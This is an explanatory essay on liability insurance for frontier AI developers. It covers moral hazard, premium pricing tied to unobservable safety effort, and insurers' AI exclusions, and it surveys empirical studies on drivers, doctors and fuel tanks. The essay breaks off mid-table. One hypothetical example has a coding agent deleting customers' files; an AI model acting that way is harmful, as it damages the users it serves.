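# Liability Insurance and Deterrence When AI Developers' Safety Effort Is Hard to Observe

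## What is being insured, and who insures frontier AI developers?

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees, for a fee, to pay the damages that a person or company owes to others. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers buy it, and in many places the law requires them to. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, buy it too, although their coverage is small compared with the harm that some of them think their products could cause. Liability gives a company a financial reason to avoid harming people, and economists have studied for decades how insurance can weaken that reason by having the insurer pay instead. How much of the incentive remains depends largely on how well the insurer can observe the company's precautions, and many of an AI developer's precautions are hard for outsiders to observe.

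### Terms

Liability to third parties is a legal duty to compensate people outside the company for harm it has caused them. Suppose a developer's model steers the robots in a customer's warehouse and a robot crushes a visitor's foot. If the visitor sues the developer and wins, the developer's liability insurer pays. If the developer's own data centre catches fire, the developer itself suffers the loss and needs property insurance to cover it.

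Under a negligence rule, a company pays only for harm it caused by taking less care than the law requires. If a coding agent deleted customers' files, its developer would probably lose a negligence case if it had never checked for that behaviour, but would probably win if it had run sensible tests and no reasonable test would have caught the fault. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting, so a contractor whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if the crew took every precaution. Courts have not yet settled which rule and what standard of care apply to most harm from AI models.

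The premium is the price of the policy. If an insurer expects a developer to cause a $100 million loss once in a hundred years, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A policy with full cover, which pays the whole loss, will cost somewhat more than $1 million a year because the insurer has costs and wants a profit. Most policies give partial cover, usually through a deductible, which is the first part of a loss and falls on the policyholder, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. With a $5 million deductible and $50 million of insurance above it, the developer pays the first $5 million and the last $45 million of a $100 million judgment, or $50 million in total. An exclusion removes a cause of loss from the policy altogether. Home insurance often excludes floods, for example.

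Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A cyclist who has insured a bicycle against theft may stop carrying the heavier of two locks, because it is a nuisance and now mostly protects the insurer's money. The cyclist need not be committing fraud or want the bicycle stolen.

In this literature, care means what a company does to make a given activity safer, and activity level means how much of the activity it does. A taxi firm can take more care by fitting better brakes, or lower its activity level by sending out fewer taxis. For an AI developer, testing a model for another month before release is care, while offering it to ten million people instead of a hundred million lowers the activity level. A court hearing a negligence claim against the taxi firm will examine the brakes closely but will seldom ask whether the firm should have run fewer taxis.

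An insurer may also observe care that it cannot easily write into a contract. Suppose an insurer's engineer spends a week at a developer's offices and concludes that the safety team is too small and that managers ignore it. The insurer could decline to renew the policy or quote a higher price next year. But it would struggle to enforce a clause that cuts the payout if "managers ignore the safety team", because a judge would have no good way to decide, two years later, whether they had. A clause requiring two-step login on every administrator's account is easier to enforce, because login records show whether the developer complied. Care that can be proved in this way is contractible, meaning that a premium or a policy condition can depend on it.

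### Policies older than the technology

Software companies conventionally buy several kinds of insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance (E&O) pays when a customer loses money because the product failed, as when an accounting tool misstates a client's tax. General liability insurance pays mainly for bodily injury and property damage. Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of a breach, such as the theft of users' records. Directors' and officers' insurance protects the people who run the company. Criddle and Harris reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold traditional business insurance, but insurance professionals told them that model providers would struggle to insure the full damages they might owe (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, 2025).

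Insurers drafted most of this wording before generative AI came into wide use. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026) describes these older policies as generally understood to cover losses from AI because they do not exclude them. That coverage may be less certain than this suggests. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on research that found most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims under cyber, E&O and third-party cover. A developer with such a policy might be paid, but could well face a lawsuit with its own insurer first.

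Insurers are now removing the ambiguity, mostly in their own favour. The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers copy into their policies. Its optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies became available in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest version pays nothing for bodily injury, property damage or injuries such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state insurance commissioners, who must approve policy wording in much of the American market, granted over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

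Those counts don't measure how many insurers apply the exclusions. An insurer with an approved exclusion may still sell some clients a policy without it, and CSIS expects the next round of renewals to show how many insurers use the option. The filings also concern corporate policies in general, and most corporate policyholders are businesses such as banks, hospitals and shops that use AI but don't train it. An AI exclusion would leave a bank covered for everything else it does. A frontier developer does little else, so its general liability policy would cover little more than ordinary accidents, such as a visitor falling at its office.

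Insurers have fairly clear reasons for not wanting to cover generative AI. They have long judged new risks by a nine-part test known as the Berliner framework, which the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied to generative AI in 2025. According to CSIS's summary, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria outright: the largest possible loss is too big, there is too little history to estimate how often losses will happen, and the insurer knows far less than the customer does. The insurer cannot see which models a customer runs, what the customer uses them for, or whether the controls the customer describes exist. CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental failure because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are insuring.

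Large losses are harder to insure when they are correlated. A home insurer can use premiums from many houses to cover a few fires because most of the houses will not burn in the same week. But thousands of businesses may rely on one AI model, and a single fault in it could cause them all to file claims at once. CSIS compares this pattern to terrorism or a pandemic. It also cites figures from Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, showing that American lawsuits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. This increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is measured from a year when the technology had few users and does not show how much defendants will pay.

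### Cover written for AI

There is a small market for policies that explicitly cover AI risks. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. The reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool, which it evaluated before agreeing to the policy. Beazley, another specialist insurer, asks applicants a structured set of questions about how they govern their use of AI and makes cover conditional on their answers. Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell AI cover.

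According to CSIS, the most coverage a policyholder can get in this market is $25 million to $50 million. That could be ample for a firm that sells a hiring tool or a customer-service bot. Insurers can cover AI like the mortgage tool at present because it does one job, and they can run it on past applications and count the errors. A general-purpose model is harder to test this way because people use it for tasks that neither the developer nor the insurer has listed, and there are no past cases of the losses that worry people most.

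Cyber insurance took about twenty years to develop from narrow exclusions in the late 1990s into a mature, separate market. Specialist AI insurers are deliberately following the same path, but AI may advance too quickly to give them that long.

### What frontier developers have

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's AI cover is the up to $300 million that OpenAI reportedly secured for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. The figure comes from unnamed sources in a Financial Times story summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source told the newspaper that the true amount was significantly lower, and all of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI would need against a series of multibillion-dollar claims. The $300 million is best read as an upper limit as of October 2025. Even that amount would cover only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic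 agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

So the developers have turned to their own money. OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on roughly $60 billion of investors' funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Self-insurance means keeping the risk and setting money aside to cover possible losses.

A more formal version is the captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. An oil company might pay premiums to its captive each year and claim from it when a rig is damaged. Captives are becoming more common around AI, as Naik described in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (2026), but the growth is in insurance for physical damage to data centres, not for harm to other people. A developer that claims from its own captive is moving money between two of its own accounts, so it has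 as much reason to prevent the loss as it would without insurance. That changes only if the captive buys reinsurance, meaning insurance for insurers, because outsiders then carry part of the cost.

None of this is settled practice. Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* to build the company's insurance function "from the ground up".

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that American securities law requires before such a sale, lists the risks to investors. Anthropic told them that its existing insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). In a passage quoted by Nolan in *Anthropic’s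 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company also warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic named a shortage of expertise as well as of capacity. A shortage of capacity means insurers do not have enough money to compensate victims. Even with more capital, insurers without the expertise to judge risk could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they would have no basis for charging them different prices.

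Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus because investors who have been warned will find it harder to sue. Anthropic's statement therefore shows that the company thought a lack of insurance capacity was a serious enough possibility to disclose, but it doesn't establish that insurers lack the capacity. However, the rest of the market also suggests that they do, and Anthropic gains nothing obvious by making itself sound uninsurable.

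*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a contractual promise to bear someone else's loss. For example, a software company might promise to pay a customer's legal fees and damages if a photographer sues over an image the software made. Without a cap, nobody can say in advance what the promise will cost. According to CSIS, AI vendors also shift risk the other way by limiting what customers can claim from them, which leaves the remaining losses to the businesses that deploy the models and then to consumers. One contract can do both, for instance by capping claims over wrong answers while leaving the copyright indemnity uncapped. A developer's incentives depend on which harms it remains liable for and which it has shifted to its customers, which cannot be determined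 from a headline figure for its insurance.

Sellers, citing the prospectus, reported that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Accounts differ on how much the company paid itself. CSIS says Anthropic paid from its balance sheet, Semafor reported that only some of the money came from the company's own funds, and EconoFact considered the exact share unclear. The case is an awkward guide to safety because authors sued over the use of their books, not over a model running out of control. But it does show that a frontier developer could meet a ten-figure liability at least partly with its own cash and continue operating.

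OpenAI has published nothing comparable. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company had filed confidentially for its own IPO. OpenAI has since delayed the IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until its prospectus becomes public, the only available figure for its AI cover is the disputed $300 million.

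### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Most of a catastrophic loss would be uninsured today. The developer would pay first, from its own assets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. He also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so people harmed by its models would compete with its suppliers for the money.

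If an accident did $1 trillion of damage (an invented figure, but not an absurd one for a pandemic) and all of the $131 billion went to the victims, Anthropic would pay for about 13 percent of the harm, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company has less reason to be careful, even if it has never bought insurance, because its losses stop at bankruptcy however large the harm is. This problem is separate from moral hazard, and for catastrophic harm it is the one that exists now.

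Moral hazard from insurance is at present confined to smaller claims, such as data breaches, faulty products and defamation suits, that fall within a few tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers pay these claims, or may have to, and developers could already be taking less care as a result. Full cover for the largest losses has only been proposed, so its effect on developers' care is still hypothetical. Some proposals would compel developers to insure. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get. Any scheme that filled the gap in cover would compensate more victims, but it would also relieve developers of some of the loss that now gives them a reason to prevent accidents.

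## Why does full cover preserve care only if insurers can see it?

Long before anyone built AI, people worried that liability insurance would make its buyers careless. At the start of the nineteenth century many Europeans would have thought such insurance immoral, the Soviet Union later banned it, and some American states still forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, which courts award as punishment. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) recounts this history and reports that by 1990 liability insurers were paying more than 90 percent of the compensation under American accident law. If insurance removed every reason to take care, the law could hardly have deterred anyone by then.

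Full cover preserves the incentive to take care if a customer who prevents a dollar of expected harm gets a dollar off the premium. If the premium stays the same, the incentive disappears. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed insurers that can observe a customer's care and insurers that cannot. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, extended the analysis to people who insure against having to compensate others.

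### The best level of care

Care costs money, so the best level of care is usually below the maximum. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that does 100 of damage. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15 percent, so the expected loss is 15. Spending 3 on care lowers the chance to 10 percent, so the cost of care plus expected harm is 13. Spending 6 lowers the chance to 8 percent, but the total rises to 14 because the additional 3 reduces expected harm by only 2.

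In general, let x be spending on care, h the harm an accident would cause, and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Society's total expected cost is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At x*, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Now take an invented frontier developer that is about to release a model. The model might cause an accident that does $1,000 million of harm, and as things stand the chance of this is 2 percent, so the expected harm is $20 million. The developer could first spend $6 million on an evaluation programme, testing the model for dangerous behaviour and fixing what it finds. The programme would cut the chance to 1 percent and the expected harm to $10 million. Society would pay $6 million to avoid $10 million of harm, and the total expected cost would fall from $20 million to $16 million. (Nobody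 knows the probabilities for a real model this precisely.)

### Care without insurance

Under strict liability the developer pays for its own precautions and pays h whenever it causes the accident. Its expected cost is therefore x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses x*. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the first proof to the economist J. P. Brown in 1973. The developer in the example buys the programme because its expected cost is $16 million with it and $20 million without it.

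That comparison assumes the company is risk neutral, meaning it considers a 2 percent chance of losing $1,000 million no worse than a certain bill for $20 million. Most people are risk averse and would pay more than $20 million to avoid the gamble, as would a company that a $1,000 million judgment could ruin. This is the reason to have liability insurance. Shavell shows that if no insurance existed and injurers were risk averse, it would be best to set damages somewhat below the harm, accepting slightly less care to spare injurers some of the risk.

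### Full cover when the premium depends on care

Suppose an insurer can see how much care the developer takes and charges a fair premium, p(x)h, which equals the claims it expects to pay. The developer's care and premium together cost x + p(x)h, so it chooses x*, just as it did without insurance. It no longer bears any risk, because it pays a known premium instead of facing a possible $1,000 million judgment.

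In the example, the insurer quotes a premium of $20 million to a developer without the programme and $10 million to a developer with it. The programme costs $6 million and lowers the premium by $10 million, so the developer buys it. Competition makes the insurer offer the lower premium, because an insurer that saw the programme and still asked for $20 million would lose the customer to a rival.

Shavell, citing the 1979 article, notes that an insurer able to check for care only after an accident can get the same result by refusing to pay customers who skipped an agreed precaution. The insurer could charge $10 million for a policy that is void unless the developer runs the programme. A developer that skipped the programme would save $6 million but bear the whole expected loss of $20 million, on top of the premium it had already paid.

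A clause like that works only to the extent that the insurer can prove its case. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, point out that moral hazard would vanish if a contract could specify the customer's care in every respect. Real contracts cannot do this. Car insurance policies, for example, do not specify how closely a driver must watch the road. If an AI developer finishes its testing before it signs the policy, the insurer only has to see the results and set the price. If the developer promises to keep testing all year, the insurer must be able to write that testing into the contract and verify it, or the developer can collect the discount and then stop testing.

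### Full cover when the premium is flat

An insurer that cannot see care has to charge the same premium, F, whatever the developer does. If the developer spends x on care, its total cost is x + F. Spending more on care does not change F, so the cheapest choice is to spend nothing.

The insurer can anticipate this, so it charges $20 million. If it charged $10 million in the hope that the developer would run the programme, the developer would skip it, and the insurer would lose an average of $10 million per policy.

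| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost without the programme | With the programme | Does it buy the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20m | $16m | Yes |
| Full cover, premium depends on care | $20m | $16m | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $20m | $26m | No |

This problem arises even if the developer is honest. Before signing, the developer would like to promise to run the programme in return for a $10 million premium, because it would then pay $16 million in total. But once it has the policy, the programme costs it $6 million and saves it nothing. The insurer knows this, so the developer ends up paying $20 million, $4 million more than if it could prove its care. The developer therefore has its own reason to look for a way to prove it.

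### Why accident records don't solve the problem

Shavell accepts that an insurer charging a flat premium can still raise it after a claim, as car insurers do, and that over several years this gives even a fully insured customer some reason to be careful. Parra and Winter add that past accidents affect future prices only if they reveal something lasting about the customer, such as that a driver is habitually reckless.

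When disasters are rare, accident records are weak evidence of a developer's care. An insurer might think it equally likely that the developer in the example runs the programme every year or never runs it. After ten years without an accident, the insurer should raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only about 53 percent, because even a careless developer has an 82 percent chance of ten clean years. An accident would be stronger evidence, but would still leave a one in three chance that the developer had been careful. An insurer of thousands of cars can learn from crashes which drivers to charge more, but an insurer of a handful of AI developers would have to observe their care directly.

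### What the result assumes

Shavell's result holds in a simplified world, and some of the simplifications matter more than others.

Premiums have to be fair. A fixed fee for the insurer's costs and profit would not change the developer's choice, but with a surcharge of 30 percent on expected claims, the programme would save the developer $13 million in premiums, which overstates its value. More seriously, the insurer has to know how much each precaution reduces the risk, as well as whether the developer takes it. An insurer could watch every hour of the evaluation programme and wrongly conclude that it cut the chance of an accident only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. It would then take $2 million off the premium, and the developer would not spend $6 million on the programme to get that discount.

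Damages have to equal the harm, and victims have to collect them. If courts awarded only half the harm, or if half of all victims never found out which company's model had hurt them, the programme would save the developer only $5 million in expected liability, so the developer would not spend $6 million on it, with or without insurance. Premiums cannot restore the missing incentive, because an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay.

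The developer also needs enough assets to pay damages, since a judgment-proof company has less reason to insure or to be careful.

Courts have to be accurate. Under strict liability they need only decide who caused the harm and measure it, but under a negligence rule they must also work out x* and how much care the developer took. If they do this perfectly, negligence also produces the right level of care, and nobody buys liability insurance. The developer in the example could spend $6 million on the programme and owe nothing even if the accident happened, or skip the programme and pay $20 million to insure its own negligence, so it would choose the programme.

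Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that American physicians carried virtually complete insurance, usually with no deductible, even though they faced a negligence rule. Danzon attributed this to mistakes by courts, which Shavell's 1982 model had assumed did not occur.

### Why Shavell would still allow the insurance

Shavell concluded in 1982 that selling liability insurance is socially desirable even if insurers cannot see what their customers do and a flat premium leads to less care. In a passage that Danzon quotes, Shavell went further and wrote that "it is not socially beneficial for the government to intervene".

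On this argument, a ban on liability insurance would hurt injurers and help nobody. Injurers buy insurance voluntarily, so they must expect to be better off with it. Victims receive damages equal to their losses whether or not the injurer is insured, so more frequent accidents would not make them worse off. Even without a ban, injurers would tend to avoid the worst outcome by buying partial cover, because full cover at a careless customer's price is poor value. Care would still fall short of x*, but Shavell shows that even a dictator who could move money freely could do no better without controlling care directly.

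Arnott and Stiglitz warn in *Moral hazard* that finding too little care does not by itself prove a market inefficient, given what insurers can know. To improve on the market, a government must be able to see or do something that insurers cannot.

The argument assumes that victims are fully compensated, which is hard to accept for the worst AI accidents. No payment makes people indifferent to the death of a relative. Shavell replies that the case for insurance still holds if courts set damages for a death high enough to deter properly, for example $5 million, but that regulating insurance might be worthwhile if actual awards are too low. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that the argument needs modifying when injurers cannot pay for all the harm they do. People whom a bankrupt developer could not compensate would have a direct interest in how careful it was.

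Shavell's defence of insurance when care is hidden therefore applies much less well to a catastrophe than to the smaller claims that developers' existing policies might pay. It also gives no general support to requiring developers to insure. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when they cannot. A law requiring frontier developers to hold full cover could have either effect, depending on what their insurers can see.

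### How much of the saving the developer keeps

Insurers can usually observe some, but not all, of the care a developer takes. The following accounting formula illustrates these intermediate cases, but it is not one of Shavell's results.

Let q be the share of each loss that the insurer pays, so that full cover means q = 1. Let t be premium responsiveness, the fraction of a true fall in expected insured loss that the insurer passes back as a lower premium. Suppose the developer prevents one dollar of expected harm. It saves 1 − q directly, on the share of the loss it would have paid itself. The insurer saves q and returns q·t of that to the developer. In total the developer keeps

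(1 − q) + q·t

of each dollar of expected harm it prevents. The rest, q(1 − t), goes to someone else.

The evaluation programme costs $6 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a developer with full cover will buy it only if the insurer passes back at least 60 percent of the saving. If the insurer passes back all of it (t = 1), the developer comes out $4 million ahead. At t = 0.2 the developer would get back only $2 million and lose $4 million overall, so it doesn't buy the programme.

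A developer would still take some precautions if its premium responded only weakly to care. A $1 million fix that prevented the same $10 million of expected harm would be worth making if the premium fell by more than $0.10 for each dollar of expected harm prevented, so a developer would still make it at t = 0.2. Among precautions that prevent the same amount of harm, developers would drop the most expensive first. For a frontier developer, these probably include long delays before release and large research teams. It would still change a security setting that takes an engineer an afternoon, even if the premium responded only slightly.

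Premiums can fully reflect a group's losses but respond only weakly to each member's. Suppose one insurer covers ten similar developers and charges them all the same premium, based on their combined expected losses. If one of them runs the programme, the group's expected losses fall by $10 million and every premium falls by $1 million. The developer that paid for the programme gets a tenth of the savings and its nine competitors get the rest, so t is 0.1 even though the insurer passed on the full $10 million.

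The formula also leaves out losses that no policy covers. Danzon includes such losses in a model of doctors, who lose time and reputation when a patient sues even if an insurer pays the damages. An AI developer could lose customers after an accident. If the $1,000 million accident would also cost it $500 million in lost business, halving the risk would save it another $5 million in expectation. With the $2 million it keeps when t = 0.2, the total saving is $7 million, which makes the programme worth buying. A developer with full cover and an inattentive insurer might therefore still be careful to avoid such losses, but the accidents that drive customers away are not always the ones that do the most harm to other people.

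### A model of an AI insurer

*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) formally models this problem for a company that sells software for diagnosing Covid-19. The company chooses how much effort to put into the software by collecting more training data. The insurer sees the losses but not the effort. It charges a fixed premium and agrees to pay a set share of any loss, so the company weighs the cost of effort against only the part of the avoidable loss that it still bears. This is the case where t = 0 in the terms used above, and with full cover the company makes no effort.

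The model also includes the number of users. A program can repeat the same mistake on every patient, whereas a careless doctor can harm only so many people in a day. On the paper's figures, a false alarm costs $216 in lost work, and a missed infection costs nearly $4,700, mostly because the patient goes on to infect colleagues. If the company bears 10 percent of the losses, cutting both error rates by one percentage point saves it about $490 when the software has 100 patients and about $490,000 when it has 100,000. Wide deployment therefore makes effort more worthwhile to a company that still bears some of the loss, but not to one with full cover at a fixed premium, because reducing errors saves that company nothing however many patients it has.

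Ge and Zhu also separate losses that a company's effort can reduce from losses caused by "inherent uncertainty", their term for failures that nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. This uncertainty raises the premium for careful and careless companies alike. Their model assumes that it does not depend on the company's effort and that it shrinks as the whole field learns more. That may be reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but it fits frontier developers less well, because one of the main purposes of their evaluations is to discover how an AI system might fail. Much of their care would therefore go into reducing uncertainty that Ge and Zhu's model treats as beyond their control.

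Insurers also have an easier task in the medical example than they would with a general-purpose model. Ge and Zhu propose covering only software that meets the 80 percent accuracy they say American regulators require of home Covid tests. An insurer can check that by running the software on patients whose condition it already knows, and therefore has less need to know how hard the company worked. No comparable test exists for the chance that a general-purpose model will contribute to a disaster that has never happened, so the insurer would have to judge the developer's effort more directly.

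## Has liability insurance made people less careful in practice?

Economists have looked for moral hazard in traffic deaths, hospital injuries, leaking fuel tanks and accidents at work. Some have asked whether people take less care once they have insurance, and others whether insured people take more care when their premiums depend on their precautions. Insured drivers probably take less care, although economists haven't settled how much less. The evidence that tying premiums to precautions increases care is more convincing, but the best of it comes from filling stations in a single American state.

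### Why accident rates alone prove little

Suppose 500 drivers buy generous insurance and have 60 crashes in a year, while another 500 buy the legal minimum and have 40. Generous insurance may have made the first group less careful. Or the first group may have included more people who bought extra cover because they knew they were more likely to crash, such as those who drive home on icy roads at three in the morning. Economists call this tendency of riskier people to buy more insurance adverse selection. It could produce the same figures even if nobody drove differently after buying a policy.

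Kansas banks that joined the state's deposit insurance system failed more often than banks that stayed out, an example given in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011). The members may have taken more risks because they were insured, or the system may have attracted banks that were already taking risks.

Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié developed a standard test for this kind of problem. It checks whether, among customers who look the same to the insurer, such as drivers of the same age with the same type of car, those with more cover have more accidents. When Chiappori and Salanié tried it on inexperienced French drivers in 2000, they found no such pattern. A pattern could have come from adverse selection, moral hazard or both. Finding none doesn't rule out moral hazard, because cautious people may buy more insurance, and their good driving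 would hide any carelessness that the insurance caused. French law also required all of these drivers to carry liability insurance, so their cover differed only in whether they had insured their own cars.

To isolate moral hazard, researchers need to study people whose insurance changed for reasons unrelated to how risky they were. Most examples come from new laws.

### Drivers who had to buy insurance

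Most American states began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance at different times between 1970 and 1998. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used these laws to study how insurance affects road deaths. A compulsory insurance law changes nothing for people who would have bought insurance anyway, but it could make newly insured drivers less careful. It could also make drivers who remain uninsured more careful, because they are now breaking the law and want to avoid the police.

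Cohen and Dehejia compared each state with itself before and after its law, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. They then used the laws as an instrumental variable, counting only the changes in insurance that the laws had caused. They estimated that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2 percent.

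This estimate is surprisingly large. If the 1 percent of drivers who became insured had previously caused 1 percent of road deaths, they would have had to cause three times as many to raise the total by 2 percent. Uninsured drivers are probably more dangerous than average, so the increase in deaths they caused could be less extreme, but it would still be large.

The estimate also fits poorly with another result in the same paper. If a law cuts the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 points, and each point of reduction raises deaths by 2 percent, the law should raise deaths by nearly 5 percent. But Cohen and Dehejia's main direct estimate of the laws' effect on deaths was negative and not statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful and offset some of the harm. But that would have lowered both estimates, so it doesn't explain why one implies more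 deaths and the other fewer. The calculations may cover different years, since the data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. When Cohen and Dehejia used only the four years around each law, the instrumental-variable estimate kept its sign but was no longer statistically significant.

Some other evidence suggests that insurance affects driving. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of insurance that drivers had to carry. But states choose their own minimums and may change them for reasons connected with road safety. Sarit Weisburd used a comparison in Israel that depends less on the choices of legislators or drivers. Many Israeli employers provide car insurance as a benefit and cover costs that a driver would otherwise pay after an accident. Weisburd found that drivers with this benefit had more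 accidents than drivers who paid for themselves. Drivers with the benefit may drive differently for other reasons, but expecting to crash was not why they had generous coverage.

Taken together, these studies make some moral hazard among drivers likely. I would not carry the 2 percent figure over to anything else.

### Laws that reduced liability itself

Sixteen states adopted no-fault insurance in the early 1970s. Under no-fault, a driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the law limits lawsuits over less serious injuries. These laws matter here because insurance can weaken liability's deterrent effect only if liability deters people to begin with.

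Earlier studies of no-fault laws disagreed. As Cohen and Dehejia recount, Landes found in 1982 that the laws increased deaths, Zador and Lund reran the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two other teams found no significant effect. In 2001, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found a significant increase, while David Loughran's study for the RAND Corporation found no effect on fatal accidents.

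States usually adopted no-fault and compulsory insurance together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cohen and Dehejia did so by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance and ordinary lawsuits. They estimated that no-fault raised deaths by about 6 percent, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide, and kept that figure in the published paper (Cohen and Dehejia 2004). The estimate was at the low end of the range that Cummins, Phillips and Weiss had found. Deaths also tended to be higher in states that restricted lawsuits more tightly, as one would expect if the restrictions were responsible. However, over the four years around each law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

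Liability may have a modest effect on driving, but the evidence is mixed. Drivers have other reasons to be careful, most obviously that a crash can kill them too. The people who decide when an AI model is ready for release rarely face similar physical danger from it, so liability could matter more to them than to drivers, though we can't tell from the road studies whether it does.

### Doctors and hospitals

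American doctors might seem to offer an ideal test of whether liability insurance makes people careless. Their insurance is almost complete, and Danzon adds that insurers based premiums on past claims less often than their data would have allowed.

But there was little liability for insurance to dull. Danzon estimated in 1985 that at most one in five incidents of malpractice led to a claim, and that fewer than half of these claims brought the patient any compensation. An insurer therefore paid damages for fewer than one incident in ten. Even perfectly priced premiums would have reflected only a small part of the harm. (Danzon called these estimates rough. They combine a review of hospital records in California with later counts of claims.)

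Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that in the mid-2000s limited damages for harms such as pain and suffering, which reduced how much doctors and hospitals could lose in a lawsuit. Preventable injuries in hospitals then rose compared with states that had not changed their laws. Liability therefore seems to have made hospitals more careful, even though insurance is widespread in medicine.

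Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found less cause for worry in American military hospitals, where serving soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment but their families could. Hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, and these patients did no worse on the outcomes Frakes and Gruber could measure. Some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits apparently costs money without making patients safer. An AI developer might likewise respond to liability with warnings and paperwork that protect it in court but prevent few accidents.

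These two studies examine changes in patients' rights to sue, not in doctors' insurance, so neither measures moral hazard directly. A direct test would need a change in doctors' coverage, or in how insurers price it, while liability stayed the same.

### Filling stations in Michigan

Michigan came close to doing this with underground fuel tanks in 1995. Most of these tanks are at filling stations. Older ones are made of bare steel, which rusts, and the fuel can leak into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate anyone it harmed. Owners could do this by buying private insurance or joining a state fund that offered similar cover.

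Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds. A station typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or thirty-year-old steel, and fuel taxes supplied most of the remaining money. Premium responsiveness was therefore zero. An owner who replaced a rusting tank paid for the work, but almost all the savings went to the fund.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Michigan's owners had cover both before and after the change, and careful and careless owners could not sort themselves between the state fund and private insurance. Yin and colleagues could therefore compare a state that switched to risk-based prices with two neighbours that did not.

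Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. In 1997 one insurer asked $825 a year to cover a station with three new fibreglass tanks and $3,800 for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975. Another insurer refused to cover the older station. One large insurer raised premiums by 10 to 20 percent after a leak. Yin and colleagues calculate that a station replacing three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums in the first year. On their assumptions, doing the work a year earlier than planned would cost roughly $2,700, so an owner with private insurance had a financial reason to replace the tanks sooner.

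They then counted reported leaks at every site in the three states.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
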